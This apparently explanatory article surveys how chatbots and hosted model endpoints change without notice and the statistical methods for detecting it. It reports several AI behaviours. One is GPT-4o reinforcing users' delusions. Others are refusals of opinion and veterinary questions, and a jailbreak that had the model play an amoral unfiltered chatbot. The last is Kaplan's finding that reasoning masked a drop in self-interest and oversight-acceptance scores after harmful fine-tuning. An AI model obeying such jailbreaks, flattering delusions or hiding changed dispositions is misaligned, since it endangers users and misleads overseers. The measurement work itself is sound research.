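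On the Wikipedia questions, the March version of GPT-4 got the format wrong. The researchers let the models search Wikipedia through LangChain, a popular software framework that required each reply to follow a fixed format. In one example, the March version correctly found that two politicians were both Democrats but did not use that format, so LangChain returned an error message instead of the answer. GPT-4's exact-match score rose from 1.2 to 37.8 percent between March and June, and at least part of that increase probably came from better formatting rather than better research.

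Chen and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions and that this explained many of the changes. To test this, they wrote instructions that required little knowledge or reasoning. One was to answer yes or no inside square brackets. GPT-4 complied 99.5 percent of the time in March and 0.5 percent in June. The June version put its answers in brackets but capitalized the first letter, which the scoring counted as a failure. The change would have broken a program that looked for an exact match, though a human reader would hardly have noticed it.

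Other results are harder to attribute to strict scoring. When told not to write "sorry" or "as an AI model" in response to sensitive questions, GPT-4 complied 74 percent of the time in March and 19 percent in June. It also got worse at combining instructions. Its scores on three simple formatting instructions given separately changed by no more than four points, but its score for removing quotation marks and adding a comma to each word in the same task fell by 24 points.

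The evidence for a general decline is still mixed, because the June version seems to have followed LangChain's format better than the March one. Narayanan and Kapoor asked in their talk whether such tests measure something intrinsic to a model or an artifact of the prompt. But for a user with one fixed prompt, the artifact may be all that matters, because it can stop their program from working with the new version.

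### Questions that GPT-4 stopped answering

One of the largest changes was in how often GPT-4 answered opinion questions. The researchers gave it 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls and told it to pick the best single option. It answered 97.6 percent of them in March and 22.1 percent in June. For example, the March version predicted that the United States would become less important in the world, while the June version called the question subjective and said that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions.

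GPT-4 also became less likely to answer sensitive questions that OpenAI's models were not supposed to answer directly. It answered 21 of 100 in March and five in June. Its average response shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140, partly because it had largely stopped explaining its refusals. The researchers then repeated the questions using a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions. This one told the model to play an amoral chatbot with no filter. GPT-4 answered 78 percent of the questions in March and 31 percent in June. OpenAI would presumably count this as progress, though a user who wanted an answer might call it a decline.

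GPT-3.5's change on the opinion questions was less visible to users than a refusal, because the model answered almost all of them in both months. But 27 percent of its answers were different in June. Chance explains only a small part of this. When the researchers ran each version twice, the March version's answers differed on 2.8 percent of the questions and the June version's on 7.0 percent. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) calls this check the closest published counterpart of a null test.

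### Changed answers behind a stable exam score

The medical exam is the task most like asking a chatbot for expert advice. GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6 to 82.4 percent, but 12.2 percent of its answers changed. The June version made new mistakes but also corrected some old ones, and these changes partly cancel out in the overall score.

The published figures put limits on the number of new mistakes. Let *a* be the percentage of questions that went from right to wrong, *b* the percentage that went from wrong to right, and *c* the percentage that went from one wrong answer to another. Then

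a + b + c = 12.2

a − b = 4.2

The second line is the fall in accuracy, which is 4.2 points based on the paper's two scores, although its stated figure is 4.5. If the June version corrected no old mistakes, *b* is zero and *a* is 4.2. If no question went from one wrong answer to another, *c* is zero, *b* is 4.0 and *a* is 8.2. Therefore, between 4.2 and 8.2 percent of all the questions were negative flips.

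The figure is slightly higher for a user who had checked an answer in March and found it correct, because only 86.6 percent of the answers were right then. About 5 to 9 percent of those correct answers had become wrong by June, while up to 30 percent of the wrong ones may have become right.

GPT-3.5's overall score was even less informative, because its accuracy fell by just 0.8 points while 27.9 percent of its answers changed. The same calculation puts its negative flips anywhere between 0.8 and about 14 percent of the questions. Some of the changes in both models would have happened without an update, but Chen and colleagues do not report how often an unchanged version gave different answers to the same exam question, so the number of flips caused by the updates is uncertain.

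Negative flips occurred on the visual puzzles even though GPT-4's overall score rose by about two points. The June version failed some puzzles that the March version had solved. The paper contradicts itself on how often the output changed. Its text reports identical output on more than 90 percent of the puzzles, while a caption reports that more than 60 percent of the output changed.

The record of 90 right answers out of 100 should keep about a third of its weight if updates typically shift accuracy by 4.2 points, as on the exam, but less than a hundredth if they typically shift it by 33 points, as on the prime test. One comparison between two versions can't establish what is typical, but it shows that the same update can leave a record fairly useful in one subject and nearly useless in another.

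### What the study meant for users whose prompts stopped working

When the paper appeared, many enthusiasts already believed that GPT-4 had become worse. One widely viewed claim was that OpenAI had degraded it to save on computing costs. Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice president, had denied this, saying the company had made GPT-4 smarter. The study seemed to prove him wrong, but it had not examined OpenAI's motives or costs, and Matei Zaharia confirmed to Narayanan and Kapoor that he and his colleagues were not alleging deliberate degradation.

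The study measured the size of a change that OpenAI had disclosed. Both versions had dated names, and OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced the June models on June 13, two weeks before the general names gpt-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo switched to them. However, the announcement left out most of what the researchers found. It described GPT-4's new version as updated and improved, with a new ability to call outside tools, but didn't mention that the model might stop showing its working or start wrapping its code in extra marks.

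Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had become weaker and thought it more likely that people were noticing its flaws as the novelty wore off. But he also said that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here". Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia who had built software on GPT, told Scientific American that developers come to trust a certain behavior, and when it changes without their knowledge, the whole application starts to misbehave.

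The study is good evidence that users whose prompts stopped working may not have imagined the problem. An update could break a working prompt within three months. The fix depended on what had changed. Removing the extra marks made the code usable again, but users who relied on step-by-step answers had to find a new way to ask for them.

On July 20, two days after the paper appeared, OpenAI postponed the end of developers' access to the March versions from September 2023 to at least June 2024. A developer could run a failing prompt on the March version and, if it worked there, conclude that the model had changed. ChatGPT subscribers could not make that comparison in the app, and the study was only a rough substitute, because the researchers had tested the models through the API, without the instructions that OpenAI adds in ChatGPT.

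## Repeated tests since 2023 and how small a change they can detect

Most researchers test chatbots through the API because a program can send it thousands of prompts, whereas someone has to paste messages into the chat app by hand. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested both the API and the app and got different results.

The researchers studied how ChatGPT responds to users who are drifting into delusions or conspiracy theories. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user and was instructed to be trusting and easily led. Each conversation started from one of 14 prompts and ran for 20 turns. In one prompt, the user had slept two hours and believed that elevators were responding to his thoughts. The team ran all 14 prompts with both GPT-4o and GPT-5 Instant, using each model through the API and in the app, for 56 conversations in total. Two research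 assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviors, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as suggesting outside help. They gave each instance one to three points. The table shows the average points per reply.

| Model and route | Harmful | Helpful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o, chat app | 7.40 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| GPT-5, chat app | 2.26 | 3.22 |

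According to OpenAI's documentation, the two API names point to the models that ChatGPT uses. Yet GPT-4o scored nearly twice as high for harmful behavior through the API as in the app, and its score for referring users to help was about 40 times higher in the app. The gap in harmful behavior is 5.3 points with a standard error of about 2, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5 did slightly worse in the app than through the API, but those gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

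The measured improvement also depends on whether the model is tested through the API or the app. Moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 cut the harmful score by about 10.8 points through the API but by only 5.1 in the app. Testing only through the API would have overstated the improvement for ordinary users by a factor of about two.

### A reversal under one model name

Kirgis and colleagues compared their early October 2025 results for gpt-5-chat-latest, the API alias for GPT-5 Instant, with mid-August results for the same alias. With GPT-5 as the grader, harmful behaviors outweighed helpful ones about tenfold in August, and helpful behaviors outweighed harmful ones by a similar margin in October. Human graders scored only the October conversations and put the ratio of helpful to harmful behaviors at about 2.6 to 1, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

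The August results came from SpiralBench, a benchmark by Sam Paech, who co-wrote the paper. Its 30 prompts include the 14 the team used. Since the team didn't run the August test, differences in procedure may have contributed to the reversal. For example, SpiralBench sent its prompts to the providers' own endpoints, while the October conversations went through OpenRouter, an intermediary.

GPT-4o's scores stayed roughly level between the same two tests. This is some evidence that the procedure didn't change, since a difference would probably have moved both models' scores. But GPT-4o's helpful score was already close to zero, so it had little room to fall. Neither test included a second run on the same day to measure ordinary variation, and two dates can't show whether OpenAI made one change or several. That October, OpenAI said it had updated GPT-5 Instant, so the improvement may have been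 deliberate.

Whatever the cause, anyone who relied on the August results in October would have judged the model too harshly.

### Medical questions asked again months later

Medicine is a good field for repeated tests because exams and clinical guidelines supply the right answers. For *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* (2026), Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues gave ChatGPT 191 practice questions for the UK medical licensing exam in June 2023 and again in December 2024. Both times they used the chat app and chose "GPT-4" from its menu. The number of correct answers rose from 168 to 179 when the prompt included the five answer options, and from 130 to 156 when it didn't. The questions were public, so OpenAI's later training data could have included them.

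The team compared the rounds with McNemar's test, which calculates how likely such an uneven split between gains and losses would be if both were equally likely. For the questions without options, the paper reports a p-value of 1.00, which would mean no evidence of a change. That must be an error, because a net gain of 26 on 191 questions can't give a p-value much above 0.01.

The paper's p-values for its five subject categories fit the scores. Each p-value depends only on how many answers became correct (gains) and how many stopped being correct (losses), so a reader can work backwards from the p-values to those counts. Without the options, there were 40 gains and 14 losses. For the questions with options, the overall p-value of 0.027 implies 16 gains and five losses.

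GPT-4 had clearly improved, but in 2024 it gave wrong or incomplete answers to about 11 percent of the open questions it had answered correctly in 2023. When the questions came with answer options, the figure was 3 percent. Some of these losses may be due to chance, because the team asked each question only once per round.

In *Assessing ChatGPT-v4 for Guideline-Concordant Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, Ozturk, Ergul and colleagues (2025) found changes that nearly canceled out. They put 102 questions to ChatGPT-4 in 2024, then repeated them after 15 days and after 180 days. It answered 93, 94 and 93 correctly. Between the first and last rounds, its score on the 51 true-or-false questions rose from 47 to 50, while its score on the 51 multiple-choice questions fell from 46 to 43. Between day 15 and day 180, seven multiple-choice answers went from right to wrong and three went from wrong to right,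 a difference that could easily be chance. The 15-day repeat might have shown how much the answers vary by chance, but the paper's figures for that period conflict. The changes it lists would leave 48 correct multiple-choice answers, but it reports 47.

Accuracy can also improve while another part of the answer gets worse. Avancini and Longui (2026), in *Evaluation of ChatGPT’s reliability in answering questions about short stature*, asked ChatGPT 36 questions about children's growth, each in three wordings. They repeated the questions after three months and after a year. Three specialists scored the 108 answers from each round without knowing which round they came from. The first two rounds used GPT-4 and the third used GPT-4o. In the third round, 36 answers scored higher than in the first and 20 scored lower.

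But the share of answers that advised seeing a health professional rose from 80.6 to 85.2 percent, then fell to 34.3 percent. The rise of about five points between the two GPT-4 rounds gives a rough idea of ordinary variation, and the fall that followed was about eleven times as large. A parent who can't judge the medical content depends heavily on that advice, and couldn't tell from a record of accurate answers that it had become rarer.

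Some users see no model name. Ekenci and Altan (2026), in *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, asked 61 questions in the free web version, without logging in, in December 2024 and August 2026. GPT-4o answered the first time and GPT-5.6 Luna the second. The number of fully accurate answers rose from 53 to 57, and none of the accurate answers got worse. The p-value was 0.125, the lowest McNemar's test can give when four results change. Even if every change is in the same direction, at least six results must change for the p-value to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

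The reviewers' ratings of overall quality rose more clearly, from 3.75 to 4.82 out of five, though the reviewers knew which version they were rating. One answer overstated the role of radiotherapy in 2024 and still did in 2026. Patients may well notice that the answers have become clearer and better organized, but are unlikely to notice an error like that.

### How much an unchanged chatbot varies

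Comparing scores from two dates means little without an estimate of how much they vary when nothing has changed. In *AI in respiratory care*, ChatGPT-5 answered 60 two-choice questions on each of seven days and got between 54 and 58 right, with no trend. A researcher who tested it only on the second and seventh days would have recorded a fall of almost seven percentage points, which is larger than the 18-month gain on the UK exam questions with answer options.

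In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) measured this variation in ordinary chat apps. Each day for 30 days in September and October 2026, Vasilyev asked five configurations of Claude, Gemini and Mistral's chatbot to score 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5, then immediately asked again in a new chat. The two daily runs differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.39 points per action for Claude and Gemini, and by 0.55 for Mistral.

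With that baseline, Vasilyev identified three changes in the services that were barely visible or invisible in the apps. On several days Claude Sonnet 5 gave a later training cutoff than usual, and its scores shifted on exactly those days. Mistral's scores changed in the middle of the month, along with its interface, and did not change back. Claude Opus 5 was markedly more neutral on five days in the week before Anthropic released its successor.

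A baseline from identical prompts sent minutes apart will understate the noise if the prompt's wording or order changes between tests. Vasilyev shuffled the list of actions every day but kept the same order for both runs on a given day. For every chatbot, scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day, which Vasilyev attributes mainly to the new order. Nobody can mark a score for a president's policy as correct, so the test can detect a change but can't show whether the chatbot became more reliable.

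*The Moving Target* (2026) estimated the noise in comparisons between successive named releases of open chat models. Across 40 comparisons on tests of trustworthiness, scores changed by an average of 8 percentage points, compared with about 2.2 expected from chance. Nearly half of the changes were declines. Silent updates may well be smaller than the changes between named releases, and the estimate of chance does not account for each pair of releases having answered the same questions.

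### An instrument that states its own precision

Few repeated tests report how small a change they could have detected. Kaplan makes this criticism of the work by Kirgis and colleagues, the 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ChatLog (a 2023 project that tracked ChatGPT over time), and M. Z. Naser's 2026 work on changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models. Kaplan's own method borrows from how laboratories check a scale by weighing the same object twice and then objects of known weight.

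Kaplan tested two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. He wrote 30 questions to test self-interest, meaning whether a model turns down money, access or influence that its task doesn't require, and another 30 to test whether it accepts human oversight. Each question had six wordings. He also used 35 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. A third model classified the answers.

In his null test, every model version answered everything twice. The self-interest scores typically differed by about three percentage points between the two runs, although nothing had changed. The 2023 study's figures of 2.8 and 7.0 percent for GPT-3.5 came from a simpler check of this kind.

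Kaplan then created changes of known strength. He trained copies of the models on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. He compared each copy with one trained only on the correct answers, because any extra training can alter a model. In each comparison, he paired the two copies' answers to the same wording of a question. The six wordings of a question tend to get similar answers, so he counted them as one piece of evidence instead of six.

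The smallest change such a test will detect 80 percent of the time is 2.8 standard errors. On self-interest, this was about three points for Qwen when it reasoned before answering, and roughly 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen without reasoning, whose answers varied more. Detecting a five-point change in those cases would take 50 to 140 questions instead of 30. A better grader would hardly help, because most of the noise came from the models' randomness.

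When Kaplan found no change, he also reported how large a change the test could have missed. For example, a copy of Qwen trained on 75 percent harmful answers scored 1.2 points lower on self-interest than the copy trained on correct answers, a difference within the noise. The test could have missed a change of up to three points in either direction, and differences between servers could widen that margin by up to about three more points.

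The same rule shows roughly how small a change the medical tests could detect. The standard error of a paired comparison is approximately the square root of the number of changed results, divided by the number of questions. With 21 changes in 191 questions, the UK exam with options could reliably detect a shift of about seven percentage points. With ten changes in 51 questions, the multiple-choice part of the bowel disease test could reliably detect only a shift of about 17 points. Its score fell by about eight points, from 47 correct answers to 43, so the lack of statistical significance is weak evidence on whether ChatGPT had become worse.

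### Changes that reasoning hid

Kaplan's most surprising result came from testing the same copies of Qwen with reasoning on and off. The table shows how many percentage points lower their share of acceptable answers on self-interest was than that of the copy trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
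| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

Qwen seemed unaffected with reasoning on until 90 percent of the answers in its extra training were harmful, but with reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Medical advice followed the same pattern. The copy trained on 75 percent harmful answers gave harmful advice on 2 percent of new medical questions with reasoning and 42 percent without it.

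At the 75 percent level, just 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change, cutting the fall in self-interest scores from about 21 points to five. Fewer than 2 percent of Qwen's replies combined unacceptable reasoning with an acceptable answer, so it did not appear to be planning bad behavior and then covering it up. Kaplan suggests that the harmful training, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how Qwen answers without reasoning first. Reasoning may also give the model's earlier safety training more influence over the answer.

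A finding of "no change" applies only to the tested settings. If a provider later shortens a model's reasoning to save time or money, behavior that an earlier test missed could appear without further training.

It is unclear how far this applies to commercial chatbots. Both of Kaplan's models are small, and he changed them with data chosen to cause harm. He did not test a closed model or a provider's real update, and he leaves open whether reasoning hides as much in larger models. His questions also looked like test questions, which some models answer differently from real ones.

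### Which designs would miss a change in one subject

The designs differ in how closely they match what users see and in how well they measure noise.

| Test | Tested in the chat app? | Check on ordinary variation | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Yes, but not for the reversal | GPT-4o as a comparison | Eight behaviors in 14 conversations |
| Baskaran and colleagues | Yes | None | Five medical categories |
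| Ozturk and colleagues | Yes | 15-day repeat with inconsistent counts | Bowel disease |
| Avancini and Longui | ChatGPT, route not specified | Three-month repeat with GPT-4 | Children's growth |
| Vasilyev | Yes | Two runs a day | Opinions on US policy |
| Kaplan | No | Two runs of every version | Three kinds of behavior |

A broad test can miss a serious change in one area. In a preliminary run, Kaplan scored Qwen on seven kinds of behavior together. After the fully harmful training, the overall score fell by 2.6 points, well within the noise, although the score for self-interest alone fell by about 18.

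The UK exam would have the same problem. Only 32 of its 191 questions were about pharmacology. If an update made ChatGPT get six more of them wrong, its pharmacology score would fall by 19 points but its total by only three, less than half the smallest change the whole exam could reliably detect. A user who asked mostly about medicines would be relying on an outdated record, while the published score looked stable.

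Scoring the components of a bias separately can reveal such changes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a pinned model's answers in June and August. By August, one component of the model's bias toward "yes" or "no" had halved, another was unchanged, and the model had begun refusing two veterinary questions. The paper concludes that a model's behavior can change even when its weights are fixed.

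Even a large and statistically clear difference doesn't show what caused it. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a dated snapshot of GPT-4o to evaluate other AI agents and measured its influence on their preferences. That influence averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent model update "the only plausible explanation". But a fault in the test software could also produce eight identical zeros, and OpenAI promises not to alter its snapshots, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

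A test that avoided most of these weaknesses would ask the chat app questions with known answers, ask each one twice on the same day, and score each subject separately. If answers changed as often as they did on the UK exam with options, detecting a five-point shift in one subject would take about 345 questions. Five subjects would take more than 1,700, and someone would have to ask them all again whenever the chatbot might have changed.

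## Statistical monitoring of model services from outside

A tester who only wants to know whether a service has changed does not need to mark the answers, which is the most laborious part of those tests. A model's replies to a repeated prompt are draws from a probability distribution, so the tester can collect replies on two dates and check whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

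Researchers have mostly applied this idea to API endpoints, the addresses at which a provider serves a model to other programs. Many endpoints run open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that others can host them. An outsider can therefore run the original model and compare its outputs with the endpoint's.

### Comparing samples of text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test that needs only ordinary text output. In the main experiments, the prompts were 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles, which the model had to continue for up to 50 tokens. The tester collects several continuations of each fragment from both the endpoint and a reference, which can be the published weights or the same endpoint at an earlier date.

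The test counts the positions at which two continuations of the same fragment have the same token. It averages this count over pairs from the reference (R), pairs from the endpoint (E) and mixed pairs (M), and calculates a distance:

distance = R + E − 2M

If both sets come from one distribution, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. For example, if pairs from the same source share 12 tokens on average and mixed pairs share nine, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. The tester then shuffles the continuations, splits them into two groups at random and recalculates the distance, repeating this many times. If 1 percent of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the original one, the p-value is 0.01.

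The team tried the test on models they had altered themselves. The alterations included quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money, and watermarks, which are hidden patterns in word choice that identify a model's text. With ten continuations per fragment, the median chance of detecting an alteration was 77.4 percent. The test did much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. More than half the time, it detected that a model had received extra training on programming, although none of the prompts involved programming. Extra training therefore seems to affect a model's output well outside the subject of the training.

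In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimizations that alter a model's output. One of them, Together AI, mentioned quantization but passed every test, so either the test missed it or the tested endpoints did not use it. Percy Liang, who co-wrote the paper, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and says that no provider learned of the results before publication.

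### Tracking the probability of a single token

Each of those tests cost less than a dollar, but running them every hour adds up. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used a cheaper signal. Some endpoints return the chosen token along with the log probabilities, or logprobs, of the leading candidates, so a tester can also see how close the other candidates were to being chosen.

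The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the log probabilities of the five to 20 most likely tokens. Other users' traffic makes these numbers fluctuate slightly, so the tester repeats the request and averages the results for each token. To compare two dates, the tester takes the absolute difference between each token's earlier and later averages, then averages those differences across all the tokens to get the test statistic. Randomly shuffling the results between the two dates shows how often chance would produce a difference that large.

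To compare methods, the team made 290 altered copies of five small open models, with changes ranging from one step of extra training to the removal of every weight. It scored each method by how often the method would rate a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 50 percent. Logprob tracking scored 91.5 percent, a set of 100 algebra questions 87.8 percent, and Model Equality Testing 67.0 percent. At the prices the team used for GPT-4.1, sending each method's prompts every hour would cost 14 cents a year for logprob tracking, $332 for the algebra questions, and $146 for Model Equality Testing. Logprob tracking requires an endpoint that reports logprobs, and only 23 percent of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter did.

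### Thirty-seven suspected changes

The team then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. It compared each set of 24 responses with the next 24, and flagged a change only when the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. The team found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

Nobody has independently confirmed the 37 changes, and the count is somewhat too high. Two of them also appeared on a second endpoint for the same model, which the provider offered in free and paid versions. One change at the provider Chutes altered only the tokens, not their probabilities, which probably means a superficial change in how the service converts text to tokens. But such a strict rule must have missed some smaller changes.

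Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Published weights stay the same, but a company that hosts them can compress them, change the software around them or replace them with another model. Most of the endpoints served open-weight models, so those models would have had most of the changes even at equal rates, but their rate also appears to be higher. If all the endpoints from OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure ran closed models, the closed models had three changes in about 11 endpoint-years of monitoring, or roughly 0.3 per endpoint per year. The other endpoints had 34 in about 31 endpoint-years, or 1.1 per endpoint per year.

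The team wrote to some of the providers in June and July 2025 about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it made changes regularly. A customer who noticed a problem would probably have learned no more.

The 189 endpoints averaged 0.86 suspected changes each per year, which gives an endpoint a 65 percent chance of going six months without one. For GPT-4o, the chance was 7 percent, based on OpenAI's count of major updates. A track record from a typical endpoint therefore seems to stay current much longer than one from ChatGPT, though how long depends on the host. At Fireworks, which had 2.2 suspected changes per endpoint per year, the chance of six months without one falls to about a third. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none in almost seven endpoint-years, which fits the company's promise not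 to alter its dated snapshots.

### Prompts that leave two tokens tied

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), a method for services that don't report logprobs. A border input is a prompt after which two or more tokens are tied, or nearly tied, as the most likely next token. A slight change in the model can break the tie, and at a low temperature the answers then switch from a mixture of tokens to the same one almost every time.

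An example with invented numbers shows why temperature matters. A model gives every token a score and converts the scores to probabilities. If the leading token is *d* points ahead of the runner-up and all others are far behind, its probability at temperature *τ* is 1/(1 + e^(−d/τ)). Suppose two tokens are tied after one prompt, and the leading token is two points ahead after another. An update then adds 0.05 points to one of the tied tokens and to the leader after the second prompt. The table shows how often the favored token appears.

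| Invented example | Before the update | After the update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tied, temperature 1 | 50.0% | 51.2% |
| Tied, temperature 0.01 | 50.0% | 99.3% |
| Two points apart, temperature 1 | 88.1% | 88.6% |
| Two points apart, temperature 0.01 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

At temperature 1, a tester would need about 25,000 answers from each version to detect the change from 50.0 to 51.2 percent reliably. At temperature 0.01, a few answers are enough. If two tokens are still tied, three answers to the prompt will all match one time in four. With five tied prompts, the chance that each gives three matching answers is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand. If the update had shifted all five ties from 50.0 to 51.2 percent, this would happen about nine times in ten.

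The paper proves a general version of this. For two tokens, its measure of how easy a small change is to detect simplifies to

p(1 − p) × (δ/τ)²

where *p* is the probability of one of the tokens and *δ* is the change in the gap between their scores. For a tied prompt, p(1 − p) stays at one quarter, so the measure grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. When one token leads, p(1 − p) shrinks faster than 1/τ² grows, so the measure falls to zero. The same low temperature that makes a tied prompt extremely sensitive makes an ordinary one useless.

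Exact ties are common in practice, though in theory they should almost never happen. Chauvin and colleagues attribute them to rounding and to small variations that servers introduce. To find ties, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that give more than one answer. The team searched 131 endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers, and found at least one border input on up to 78 percent of the endpoints. They left out endpoints that cost more than 50 cents per million tokens on average, which excludes many of the most capable models.

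On altered copies of open models, B3IT scored 90 percent on the same scale as before, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The closest competitor that also used only text was Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, which scored 88 percent and cost $67 a year. The claim that B3IT costs one thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods is based on this comparison.

In the live trial, which was smaller than the search, the team checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days, using up to five border inputs and collecting three answers to each. It counted a change only if the answers stayed close to the original mixture for at least four days and then differed from it for at least four. Eight endpoints met this condition. One of the changes matches an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which records that on January 29, 2026 the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to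 Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A program that requested the first model by its full name would have received answers from a different model twice its size.

Eight changes in 53 endpoints over 23 days works out to about 2.4 per endpoint a year, almost three times the rate from logprob tracking. The two trials covered different endpoints and used different rules. With only eight changes, the true rate could be from about one to five per endpoint a year. Neither figure is a good estimate for model services in general.

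### Repeated checks and false alarms

Frequent checking makes false alarms more likely. If a test with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm is run daily on an unchanged service, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79 percent. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this trade-off as the central problem of monitoring.

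*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses e-values to limit false alarms over repeated checks. An e-value is a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the service hasn't changed. It works like the payout on a one-dollar bet that the service has changed, at odds that would be fair if it hadn't. A gambler who starts with one dollar and stakes everything on each new check ends up with the product of the e-values. If the service never changes, the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, however many checks there are. A monitor that raises an alarm when the product reaches 20 can therefore run indefinitely.

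One standard way to turn a p-value into an e-value is e = 1/(2√p). A p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, which is too low to trigger an alarm, but a second p-value of 0.01 at the next check brings the product to 25, which is high enough. A p-value of 0.64 gives an e-value of 0.625, so an unremarkable result like this reduces the accumulated evidence.

Leshin and colleagues built a monitoring system that sends an endpoint 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts every few hours. It represents each reply as a list of numbers, and together these lists form a fingerprint that the system compares with a baseline. As in Model Equality Testing, the system compares the differences between the two fingerprints with the differences within each one, and calculates a p-value by randomly shuffling replies between them. It adds up the evidence over successive fingerprints. After an alarm, the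 latest fingerprint becomes the new baseline.

The paper doesn't give its formula for e-values or its threshold for an alarm, so readers can't calculate its false alarm rate. The guarantee for the gambler also requires every bet to be fair given the earlier results, which is doubtful when all the comparisons share one baseline. A baseline that happened to be unusual would make every later fingerprint look suspicious.

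The experiments were encouraging but brief. The team made five kinds of change to models on its own server, such as replacing Qwen with Llama or quantizing the weights. The system detected four of them at the next hourly fingerprint. The fifth, a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 fingerprints to detect. The system raised no false alarms, but it had taken only a few fingerprints before each change.

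The team also monitored several companies that hosted the open-weight model Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct. In November 2025, the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, showed no changes, while almost every fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint triggered an alarm. DeepInfra may have been sending requests to a varying mix of machines, which would have left customers with no stable version to learn. In December, the system flagged a change at another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed, so the change did not come from the model itself. Providers have rarely confirmed changes that outsiders detected.

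### Whether a dated name still refers to the tested system

Anyone who relies on a published test of a model needs to know whether the model's name still refers to the system that was tested. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, compare hosted models with ordinary software. A security warning lists the affected versions of a program, and users can check which version they have by computing a hash, a short code derived from a file's contents. The name of a hosted model gives users no comparable way to check which version they are using.

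In their terms, a name is stable over some period and group of users if it always refers to the same configuration. A claim about a system is bound if the name it uses is stable for as long and as widely as people rely on the claim. Otherwise it is unbound. "ChatGPT gets 90 percent of tax questions right" is an unbound claim. It may have been true of the system someone tested, but a user who reads it six months later can't tell whether the name still refers to that system.

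The two researchers then checked whether OpenAI's labels could tie such claims to a specific configuration. Each reply from one of OpenAI's older programming interfaces includes a code, system_fingerprint, that is supposed to identify the configuration that produced the reply. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, the researchers collected 69,600 of these codes for six model names, four of them dated snapshots. They always sent the same prompt from the same account with the same settings.

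The code varied under every model name, from 37 different codes for the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-05-13 to 223 for the undated name gpt-4.1. For each name, the most common code accounted for less than a fifth of the replies. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that even dated names do not point to a stable configuration.

The codes can't support the stronger conclusion that the models behind the dated names had changed. OpenAI has not documented exactly what the code covers and now marks it as deprecated. It could differ between two server clusters that run identical weights and give practically identical answers. Ristea and Mavroudis's own definition requires the configurations to be "materially different", which a code can't show.

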